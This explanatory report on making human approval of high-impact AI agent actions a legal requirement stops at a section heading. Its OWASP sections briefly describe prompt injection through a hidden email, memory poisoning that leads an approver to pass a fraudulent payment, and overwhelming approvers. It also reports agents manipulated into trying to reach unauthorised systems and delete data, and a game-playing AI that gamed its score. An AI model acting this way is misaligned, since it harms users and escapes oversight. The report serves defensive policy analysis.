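# Human approval of high-impact AI agent actions as a legal requirement

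## What is an approval requirement, and where does the idea come from?

An approval requirement is a legal duty to hold certain actions of an AI agent until a person allows them. The idea comes from computer security guidance that companies should have a person approve an agent's more consequential actions. Lawmakers and regulators have begun to borrow it.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in other software, such as sending mail, running commands or making payments. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, describes an agent as software that perceives its environment, reasons about it, makes decisions and acts autonomously towards set objectives. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.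 The model receives a goal and a description of the tools it may use, then writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. Because the model can reach a bank account or mail server only through this software, the software can hold a request until a person approves it.

An agent at a hypothetical online shop takes 10,000 actions a day, issuing refunds, sending emails, updating stock records and paying suppliers. Twenty of these, or one in 500, would do serious harm if they went through, such as a payment into a fraudster's account or an email that discloses one customer's details to another. Nothing marks these 20 actions in advance.

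### One action at the gate

Suppose the shop's agent reads an invoice and proposes to pay a supplier $18,000. The proposal is a structured request with a payee, an account number, an amount and a reference. A sorting step then determines whether the request goes to a person. This step may be a fixed rule ("all payments above $5,000"), a label on the payment tool or a second AI model that estimates risk. If the request needs approval, the approval gate holds the payment while the agent waits or does other work. The software shows the proposed action to the approver, perhaps someone in the finance team, who allows or refuses it. If the approver allows it, the payment system sends the money. The payment should match exactly what the approver saw, so changing the account number after approval should restart the process. Finally, the system logs the request, what was on the screen, the approver's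 name, the decision and the time.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The sorting step may classify the payment as routine and let it through. The screen may show the supplier's familiar name but leave out the unfamiliar account number. The approver may click without reading, and the log may then record the approval but not what was on the screen. A statute that requires only human approval covers one step and leaves the rest to whoever builds the system.

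People often use the phrase "human in the loop" for live monitoring and later review as well as for approval. In live monitoring, a person watches the agent at work and can stop it. In later review, a person reads the log and repairs what went wrong, which works for a stock record but not for an email that a customer has already read. Approval differs from monitoring because a payment that needs approval does not go out if nobody responds, while a monitored payment does. A gate that treats ten minutes without an answer as approval is therefore a form of monitoring.

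### Excessive agency

The best-known source of the approval advice is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers the weakness that lets an application take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The entry applies whether the model made something up or followed a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in text the model will read.

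OWASP traces the weakness to three root causes. The first is excessive functionality, which means that a tool can do more than the job needs. For example, a developer who wants the agent to read documents may pick a tool that can also change and delete them. The second is excessive permissions, which means that a tool has too much access to other systems, as when a tool for reading a database uses an account that can also write to it. The third is excessive autonomy, the one that approval addresses, which means that the application carries out high-impact actions with no independent check. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

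One example involves all three. A personal assistant has access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but its mail tool can also send mail. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP says the developer can prevent this by using a tool that only reads mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or requiring the user to review every draft and press "send". Limiting how fast the assistant can send mail would reduce the damage, but OWASP lists rate limits and log monitoring separately, as measures that limit harm without preventing it.

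The first two remedies need no human attention once they are in place, and they are plainly better for an assistant that only summarises mail. They are not enough when the job itself needs the dangerous power. The shop's agent, for example, cannot pay suppliers through a read-only account. Approval is one of eight preventive measures in the entry, and it is most useful against the risk that remains after a developer has removed every power the agent doesn't need. Under a law that copied only the approval advice, people would have to guard against dangers that a narrower tool would have removed.

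OWASP advises developers to have a human approve "high-impact actions" but never defines the term. Its examples range from deleting documents and posting on social media to, in the mailbox case, sending any mail at all. A regulator would find that vagueness harder to work with than an engineer who knows the system. Read literally, the mailbox example would require an employee to approve every message from the shop to a customer.

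OWASP tells developers to enforce authorisation in the downstream system that carries out the action, rather than rely on the model to decide what is allowed. That system should check every request against the security policy, a rule security engineers call complete mediation. The approval step may sit in the downstream system or in the tool. For the shop, this means that the payment system should refuse any large payment without a valid approval. Instructing the model to "ask before paying" is much weaker, because a prompt injection that causes a bad payment can also make the model skip the question.

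### A higher ranking, and a second list

Coralogix reports that excessive agency has risen with each edition of the list, from eighth in 2023/24 to sixth in 2025 and third in the edition that OWASP (2026) published on 3 August 2026. Earlier rankings relied on practitioners' judgement, but the 2026 ranking combines their vote with data on recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote carries three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. Cyber Security News reports that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms.

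OWASP's announcement of the project (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. The incident record is biased because public databases miss the attacks that defenders stop. Prompt injection, which the voters ranked first, would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone, and Invicti reports that the project attributes this to the effort companies already put into defending against it. The incidents are evidence that agents with too much power do damage, but they do not measure how much of that damage a human approver would have stopped, which is a larger gap for a legislator.

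The 2026 entry keeps the three root causes. SC Media, in a summary produced with OWASP, describes the risk as a system receiving more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) highlights fewer tools, narrower functions and tighter permissions as remedies. The document also advises developers to stop trying to "build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that a fooled model breaks nothing important. During the drafting, the contributor xmuruaga (2026), in *LLM06*, proposed an addition for agents that hand work to other agents, so that the limits on the original user's authority would follow the request down the chain. Without such a rule, a request can gain authority as it passes between agents, before it reaches the approval step.

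OWASP also has a separate list for agents. OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. As Invicti explains the division, the LLM list covers a model that serves as a component inside an application, and the agentic list covers a model that has become an actor, with tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. Its ten entries are:

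- goal hijack, in which an attacker redirects the agent
- misuse of legitimate tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- compromised third-party components
- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of human trust in agents
- rogue agents

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights the principle behind the list, "least agency," which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs.

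The entry on human trust is directly relevant to approval. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's co-lead, recommends per-action approval among its main safeguards and also describes how an approval can go wrong. In its example, an attacker plants false information in an AI assistant's memory. Relying on that information, the assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment. Every step of the approval process worked as designed, but the approver's only information came from the system the approver was supposed to check. OWASP's threat guide also lists "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" as a separate threat, in which an attacker exploits the limits of the approver's attention. The guide recommends automating low-risk decisions and keeping people for high-risk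 anomalies, an approach that depends heavily on sorting decisions correctly by risk.

### Six design choices

Approval gates are already common in commercial products, though their designs vary considerably. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. They found some form of runtime approval, meaning approval while the agent is working, in 15 of the 21 production systems. They sorted the designs along six dimensions.

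| Design choice | Options in use or in research |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | A single command or call; a bundle of related operations; a whole plan; a change to a file; a wider permission for the agent |
| How finely approval divides the work | Per command, per tool call, per plan or checkpoint, per session, or by estimated risk |
| What makes the agent pause | Every action; a step outside a sandbox (a closed-off environment); a high risk estimate; a match with a list of dangerous patterns; the user's own rules; low confidence on the agent's part |
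| Which answers the person can give | Allow or deny; allow and remember; approve, edit or reject; approve with comments; several tiers of permission |
| How the system reduces the number of requests | "Always allow"; automatic approval inside a sandbox; risk screening; plan approval; one grant for the session; no approvals at all |
| What the person sees | A bare "Allow this action?"; the raw command; the command with an explanation of its risk; a before-and-after comparison; an outline of the plan; a summary with detail on demand |

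The choices interact, and the usual combination is poor. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user to approve each command and shows its raw text, which programmers can judge but most other people cannot. Devin, another programming agent, gives the user a fuller view by showing its plan and later its finished code changes. But Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays come with the rarer kinds of approval, while the single-command prompts that people see all day give the least information.

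Clicking "Always allow" permanently expands what an agent may do without asking. This option is the most common way for products to reduce the number of requests, and so to limit approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many repeated prompts. If the shop's finance clerk clicks it for one supplier in March, the payment system will have an approval on file for a payment in June that no person has looked at. Legislators would have to specify in the statute whether the March click counts as a person's approval of the June payment, because the software cannot determine this.

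Wang and colleagues read too much into the spread of approval and similar controls when they treat it as large-scale validation of human participation. They worked from public documentation, which shows what vendors offer but little about how carefully people use it. A vendor might also add an approval prompt because customers expect one, or because it shifts blame for mistakes to the user. They also call current human participation "broken" and argue for fewer, better-designed requests.

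### A duty and a test

A law can put the approval gate to two different uses, and similar wording can serve either.

An approval requirement is a legal duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. The law names a class of actions that the deployer must not let the agent take without a person's approval. Compliance depends on whether a person approved each action in the class. If the class is "supplier payments above $5,000", the shop breaks the law each time such a payment goes out unapproved, even if the payment was correct and harmed nobody. It complies if every payment in the class is approved, even if most of the day's 20 harmful actions are refunds and emails outside the class.

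The other is a test of what kind of system the agent is. The law places heavier obligations on autonomous agents, or bans them from some uses, and treats a system whose actions wait for human approval as a tool. Approval is then a way to qualify for the lighter rules rather than an obligation, and whether a system qualifies depends on how it works as a whole.

The two uses give deployers different incentives. Under a duty, the shop has reason to argue that a given action falls outside the class, since every action inside it takes an employee's time. Under a test, the shop has reason to add an approval step and cite it, whether or not anyone reads the requests. A test must also settle how much of the agent's work needs a person's approval for the agent to count as a tool, which a duty can leave open. If all of it does, the shop must find people to make 10,000 decisions a day. If only supplier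 payments do, an agent that issues refunds, writes to customers and changes stock records on its own still legally counts as a tool.

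## Which laws and official guidance already ask for human approval?

Failed bills and voluntary guidance come closest to a general approval requirement for AI agents. A failed California bill came closest to a binding duty, but it covered only state agencies and let them opt out when approval interfered with their work. China, Singapore and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, have published guidance that calls for a person to approve some actions. The European Union's AI Act binds companies and carries large fines, but with one exception it requires only that a person be able to intervene.

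### California: every action, unless approval is too disruptive

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows that the bill began as a statement of intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. McNerney then replaced the proposed ban with a requirement for human approval. The latest text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), requires a state agency to ensure that a human "reviews and approves any plan or action" proposed by a covered system before the system carries it out.

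The bill requires human approval for actions by any AI or automated decision system that a state agency uses to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, a term that covers 16 sectors from dams to financial services. The requirement depends on where the system is used, regardless of what the action could do, so opening a spillway and rescheduling an inspection need the same approval. The bill therefore doesn't have to define "high-impact action" or sort actions by impact, but a person must approve every action. It doesn't cover private companies, so a privately owned power company could run the same software without any approvals.

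The bill allows any human to approve an action. Each agency must designate at least one employee as "oversight personnel" to administer the approvals and take yearly training in AI safety. But the bill doesn't require the approver to have taken that training or to know about what the action affects, such as dams. It also sets no penalty for an agency that skips the approvals.

The bill makes an exception if the oversight personnel determine that prior approval is "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system". The agency must then review the system's actions periodically for accuracy and reliability instead. Suppose a state water agency uses a system that proposes a valve adjustment every two minutes, or 720 a day. If the designated employee decides that waiting for approval of each one would disrupt the system too much, it can adjust the valves without approval. A person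 must still watch the system in real time, because the exception doesn't remove the bill's separate monitoring duty. Someone must also check past adjustments, at whatever interval the agency chooses.

The bill does not define "substantially disruptive" or require any outside body to agree with the employee's decision. The same employee assesses the agency's compliance each year and sends a summary to the state's Department of Technology, which gets no power to reverse the decision. The public cannot obtain the summary under the state's public records law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 833* (2025).

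The exception also depends on disruption to the AI system, although the rule exists to protect the public from danger. An agent that works quickly loses more from waiting than a slow one, so the fastest systems would qualify most easily. An earlier version of the bill was stricter and would not have exempted new agents. It exempted only existing automated decision systems that were critical to state infrastructure, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them.

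Some exception was unavoidable, because parts of a water or power network must respond within seconds. SB 833 still made approval the default and specified which employee had to decide on any exception. McNerney argued that agencies had no standard approach to overseeing AI in vital sectors. The Assembly committee gave another reason in its analysis, which was that AI systems sometimes reach a goal in ways nobody intended. It cited a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and hitting other boats, because that scored more points than finishing the race.

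The bill moved easily at first. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37–0 on 3 June 2025 and a vote of 15–0 in the Assembly's privacy committee on 16 July. Industry groups led by the trade association TechNet opposed it, mainly because a provision separate from the approval duty would have required private companies, as well as agencies, to report AI failures in critical infrastructure, within four hours in the most urgent cases. McNerney agreed to remove that provision, and according to the committee's analysis, this appeared to settle the opponents' main concern. The approval duty drew less resistance, probably because it applied only to the state.

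On 20 August 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee placed SB 833 on its suspense file, where it keeps costly bills for a later decision. It postponed the hearing due on 29 August, then held the bill on 13 August 2026, which ended its chances in that two-year session. The bill's deadline for agencies to have their approvals in place, 1 July 2026, had already passed.

### California's second attempt, and actions that cannot wait

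McNerney had by then introduced another bill. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that SB 1011, introduced in February 2026, would require human oversight of AI in the state's electricity and gas networks. The new bill covered private utilities as well as public ones and replaced "any plan or action" with a list.

As introduced, SB 1011 applied to "high-risk" automated decision systems, including those that changed maps and other records used in operations, issued switching orders or gas-flow adjustments, ranked wildfire safety work, or recommended whether to send out emergency crews. A utility could not use such a system unless a human reviewed and approved the outcome. If the outcome amounted to an engineering decision, the approver had to be a licensed engineer. The bill also banned high-risk systems that could execute actions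 or update records on their own. It required 18 months of trial operation, with human approval of every change, before a system went live, and it had no exception for disruption.

The list covered machines that contain no AI. *SB 1011* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, gives the example of the automatic recloser, which cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line and restores it if the fault proves temporary. Some gas pipelines have valves that shut automatically when a sensor detects an earthquake. The committee warned that requiring approval of every output could stop utilities from using these devices, which are meant to prevent injuries and fires. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at publicly owned utilities.

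This objection applies even when a law's definitions are well drafted. If an action needs approval, the agent does nothing until a person responds. That is safe for the shop's $18,000 supplier payment, because the supplier can wait an hour, but unsafe for a gas valve that needs to close in an earthquake. SB 833 would have let an agency exempt such a valve, along with much else. The first version of SB 1011 would have kept the valve open until someone responded.

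The committee proposed confining the bill to AI models and leaving the details to the California Public Utilities Commission. An April 2026 version directed the commission to require approval for three kinds of model: those that carried out operational decisions without a built-in approval step, those whose recommendations a utility had set to take effect automatically, and those that could directly and foreseeably cause physical harm or an outage. It also set unusually detailed conditions for reviewers, who needed relevant expertise and enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the output. They also needed "unimpeded authority" to reject or change it without suffering for it, and their employer could not use targets or working methods that made refusal impractical.

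The amendments of 18 May appear to have deleted all of this. Under the resulting text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) reproduces, the commission must set approval requirements by 1 January 2028 for any use of AI that is "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact". Utilities must keep enough staff for "meaningful" review, and the commission decides how many are enough. The legislature would thus have left the regulator to decide which actions need approval and what counts as proper approval.

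Even this version did not reach a full Senate vote. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request.

### Guidance from China, Singapore and financial regulators

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Opinions distinguish three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between the three but do not define them. Geopolitechs points out that this leaves doubt about ordinary product features, such as whether an agent may place orders, delete files or email customers.

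Under the Chinese Opinions, the approver is the user. This suits a phone assistant that shops for its owner, but it suits the online shop less well, because the user there is the shop or its employee, and the customer whose details the agent might disclose has no say. "Authorisation" could also mean a permission that the user gives once for a whole class of actions, in which case a finance clerk who clicks "always allow" in March has authorised a payment in June. The Opinions add that users keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and the final say over it, though a final say does little to help after a payment has gone out unless the bank can recover the money.

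In sensitive sectors, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulator are to decide where agents may operate, and may require registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday office and entertainment uses, the Opinions rely on self-assessment and industry rules. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks, but also repeats a national target of more than 70 per cent adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027. Requiring human approval of every action would be hard to reconcile with that target.

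The Opinions are a policy document and direct others to write the detailed rules. On 1 July 2026, a national standards committee issued security guidelines addressed directly to organisations that deploy or use agents built on large models. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) shows that the committee consulted on them from 31 March to 15 April, before the Opinions appeared. The guidelines are not binding, but the Opinions separately call for mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. A binding approval requirement is more likely to come from those standards or from the regulators of sensitive sectors.

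Singapore's guidance is more specific about what should wait. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is in version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. It tells organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, and suggests where to put them:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create legal liability
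- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that the user sets, such as a maximum price for purchases

IMDA does not ask for human approval of every customer email and supplier payment at the shop, although its entry on irreversible actions would require this if taken literally. Elsewhere the framework describes a range of arrangements, from a human who approves every action to one who only observes. One of these requires approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The executive summary states that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

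One of the framework's case studies shows how much discretion this leaves. CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without approval but needs approval to change them. That approval lasts for the rest of the session. Users can permanently approve operating system commands for a project or by type, although CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. The framework presents this as a way to keep oversight meaningful without tiring the user. A permanent approval would have been hard to defend under SB 833, which required review of any action before execution.

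Under the framework, organisations should also keep approval requests short, state the risk clearly and, for high-risk actions, consider requiring the approver to write a justification. They should then audit the approvers. If approvers seldom reject or change what the agent proposes (a low override rate), they may be rubber-stamping, and very short response times may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias. The override rate is hard to interpret where harm is rare. Only 20 of the shop's 10,000 daily actions are harmful, so a perfect approver who reviewed every action would reject 0.2 per cent of them, almost the same rate as an approver who rejected nothing.

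The framework recommends refusing an action by default if the approval system fails or the approvers cannot be reached. This is sound advice for payments and emails, but a utility that followed it for an earthquake valve would recreate the problem in the first version of SB 1011. The framework is a non-binding guide to good practice, and IMDA expects to keep revising it.

For banks and insurers, the corresponding text is a consultation draft that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published in June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It treats human approval of all decisions as one form of oversight among several, suited to cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. For highly autonomous systems, it describes "human-in-command", in which people set the limits of the system's autonomy and manage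 its overall effects. A month earlier, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the FSB had doubts about human approval and thought it more important to keep overall accountability.

Still, the draft included approval among its controls for agents. Firms could ban some actions outright and require approval for high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope. For financial transactions, especially those with customers' money, it suggested approval by one or two people above a certain value. It did not specify that value, so a bank could set it so high that the control rarely applies. The draft also suggested keeping agents out of payment systems, so that a human has to execute the payment. It said firms should investigate approvers who consistently accept an agent's recommendations unchanged.

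The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. If a bank sets its triggers in advance, its supervisor can check the bank's records against them. The FSB told Reuters that it had strengthened the passages on agents because of responses to the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the particular risks involved. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final report in which testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

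The FSB also dropped a line from the draft that had encouraged firms to adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A bank may let an experienced clerk pay $50,000 without a second signature because it knows how such clerks behave, but it has less reason to give an agent the same approval limit, even one with a good record.

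The 12 practices in the FSB guidance are voluntary, but they may still matter to a bank because its supervisor can ask why it departed from them. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), written by the law firm Skadden about the draft guidance, says the practices are likely to influence how supervisors work in different countries.

### The EU AI Act: the power to step in

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. For most providers, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article covers only "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines by use, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. The shop's purchasing agent would normally fall outside it, however large its payments.

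The article is a rule about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
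- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

None of these requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. For example, an agent that screens job applications might reject hundreds of applicants without anyone approving the rejections. The provider can still argue that it has complied if a trained employee can understand the agent's scores, overrule them and stop the agent. (Data protection law separately restricts some decisions that a machine makes alone.) But Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could argue that oversight only after the action does not meet that standard when an agent's actions take effect at once and cannot be reversed.

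The Act does require prior human confirmation in one situation: remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where much of this identification takes place.

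Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the EU postponed this as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

### Lethal force and nuclear launch

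In the United States, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, a bill introduced in March 2026, would forbid the Defense Department to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, or to use AI to launch a nuclear weapon. The nuclear provision would strengthen existing policy. The defence authorisation act for 2025 already states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

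A nuclear launch is the easiest case for an approval rule, because nobody disputes that it is high-impact and irreversible, and requests are rare. Targeting in a conventional war is harder, because software can propose targets much faster than officers can examine them, and a requirement of "authorisation" does not specify how closely an officer must examine each one.

The main civilian texts compare as follows.

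| Text | What needs approval | Who approves | Exceptions | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 833 | Any plan or action of a covered system | Any human | Approval "substantially disruptive" | Failed in August 2026 |
| California SB 1011, as introduced | Every outcome of a high-risk system | A human; a licensed engineer for engineering decisions | None for urgency | Amended, then inactive since May 2026 |
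| China's Implementation Opinions | Decisions that need the user's authorisation | The user | Decisions left to the agent | Policy in effect since May 2026; detailed rules to follow |
| Singapore's framework | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | A trained person with relevant expertise | The organisation decides | Voluntary; version 1.5 |
| FSB guidance | Actions that meet the firm's risk-based triggers | People the firm chooses | The firm adapts it to size and risk | Voluntary; final since October 2026 |
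| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Action on a remote biometric match | Two competent people | Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the law allows | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |

### Four types of US human-in-the-loop bill

US state legislatures have written many narrower rules, mostly for one sector at a time. Khan's overview of this legislation, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026), sorts the bills into four types by how much they leave to the human.

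Laws that require only simple human review demand the least. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement", and a Kentucky law of the same year makes review depend on the level of risk. SB 833 seems to be of this type, since it didn't specify how closely the human must look. Some bills in the group also relax the rules for companies, dropping the duty to disclose AI use once a human has reviewed the result, for example in a healthcare document. Khan warns that companies can then avoid the duty with even a cursory review.

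"Worker-in-command" bills give the reviewer power over the system. The proposed federal Right to Override Act of 2025 would let healthcare workers override a clinical decision system when, in their professional judgement, doing so is best for the patient. The original version of a New York bill would have let media workers approve, deny or change any AI-generated content in the newsroom. Khan puts SB 1011 in this category because it gave workers "unimpeded authority", although the May amendments seem to have removed those words. A right to refuse has little effect if workers are too busy or too worried about their targets to use it, a problem the April version of SB 1011 tried to address.

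Bills of the third type require the human to do some independent work. California's SB 947, which the Legislature passed in 2026, would make an employer gather its own evidence before acting on an algorithm's recommendation about a worker. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes a final bill aimed at dismissals and discipline. A Washington bill would require schools to investigate for themselves before disciplining a pupil because of a predicted risk. A comparable rule would have the shop's finance clerk check the supplier's account number against the contract, instead of reading the agent's assurance that it matches. This would catch more fraud than a bare click but take far longer per request.

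The last type of rule bans AI from certain tasks altogether. An Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including patient assessments, care plans and decisions to admit or discharge, and a Texas law bars algorithms from denying health benefits. These rules avoid the problem of inattentive approvers because there is no AI proposal to approve, but they also give up any benefit from tasks the AI would have done well.

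Almost all of these bills concern decisions about a person, such as a patient, a pupil or an employee. An agent's riskiest actions are often not decisions of this kind. Most of the American bills would not apply if the shop's agent paid a fraudster or sent one customer's details to another.

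## How could a law define a "high-impact" action?

A law meant to reach the shop's agent needs some way to say which of its 10,000 daily actions matter. Existing and proposed laws draw this kind of line in five ways:

- **By type of action.** The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation makes customers prove their identity when they place a payment order, raise a spending limit or change a password online.
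- **By amount.** The EU payment rules now in force let banks skip that check for online payments of up to €30.
- **By effect on a person's rights or interests.** US federal agencies must take extra care with AI that significantly affects, for example, someone's privacy or access to credit.
- **By sector.** California's SB 833 covered every action of AI that a state agency used in critical infrastructure.
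- **By a general standard that a regulator fills in.** The last version of SB 1011 left California's utilities commission to work out which uses of AI were "high risk".

Many laws combine several of these. A legislature could also add a test of whether the action can be undone, which is separate from how much harm it does.

### "High-impact AI" in the United States and South Korea

Two governments already use the term "high-impact" in official texts on AI. In the United States it appears in M-25-21, a memorandum of April 2025 in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to manage their own use of AI. The director of the federal personnel office, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, quotes the definition in full and applies it to recruitment. AI is high-impact if an agency relies on what it produces as a "principal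 basis" for a decision or action, and if that decision or action has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and classified information

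M-25-21 adds a list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as screening job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must explain the reasons in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Determining High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* explains the Act's two-part definition of high-impact AI. The system must be "likely to have a significant impact on" human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or else endanger them, and it must be used in an area that the Act lists. The English translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten specific areas, the last of which is the assessment of school pupils. An eleventh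 item lets the government add other areas by presidential decree.

The Korean definition is narrower in one respect, because it doesn't cover a dangerous system outside the ten areas until a decree adds that system's area. M-25-21, the American text, requires an agency to consider a use's effect even if the use isn't on a list. It also protects some property and information, while the Korean definition protects only life, safety and basic rights. Neither would clearly cover a private shop's $18,000 payment to a fraudster.

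Both texts classify a system or a use of it, not individual actions. In Kupor's memo, for example, an agency using software to check résumés against a job's minimum qualifications decides whether that use is high-impact, records the decision and applies it to every applicant. If a regulator classified the shop's agent this way, correcting the number of teacups in stock would have the same status as making the $18,000 payment. This is reasonable when the consequence is a duty to test the system before deployment, since testing covers the whole system anyway, but the shop couldn't use the classification to decide which actions to hold for approval.

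The phrase "principal basis" would cause another problem in an approval law. In Kupor's view, AI output can be the principal basis of a decision "even where a human formally approves the result". But if an official independently examines the evidence and reaches their own conclusion, the output generally stops being the principal basis, and the use is generally no longer high-impact. An approval requirement that used this phrase would be circular, because whether an action needed approval would depend on how carefully somebody had approved it. A legislature could avoid this by defining high-impact actions by the effect they would have if the agent acted alone. Whether Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation applies also depends on a decision's effect on a person.

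### One amount and one payee

Payment law is a closer model, because it attaches a human check to single actions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when banks and other payment companies must apply "strong customer authentication". The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This generates a code that the bank accepts only once.

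For online payments, the regulation adds a rule called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code is valid only for that amount and payee. If the shop's clerk approves $18,000 to a supplier and malicious software then substitutes another payee, the approval is no longer valid. The bank must also protect what the payer sees on the screen from tampering.

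The link is looser when a payer approves many payments together, because the code is tied only to the total and the named payees. Read literally, the rule would allow an agent to move $10,000 from one supplier in the batch to another after approval, since neither the total nor the list of payees would change. A law on agents that allowed batch approval should tie the approval to the payee and amount of each payment.

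Authentication also has a different purpose from approval. It protects a payer from someone using their account without permission, but the shop has given its agent permission. If the shop also gives the agent the banking password and access to the phone that receives the codes, the agent could pass the check by itself. A legislature that borrowed the EU rule would have to add that a person must complete the last step and that the agent must not have access to the credentials or devices needed for it.

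### Small payments that add up

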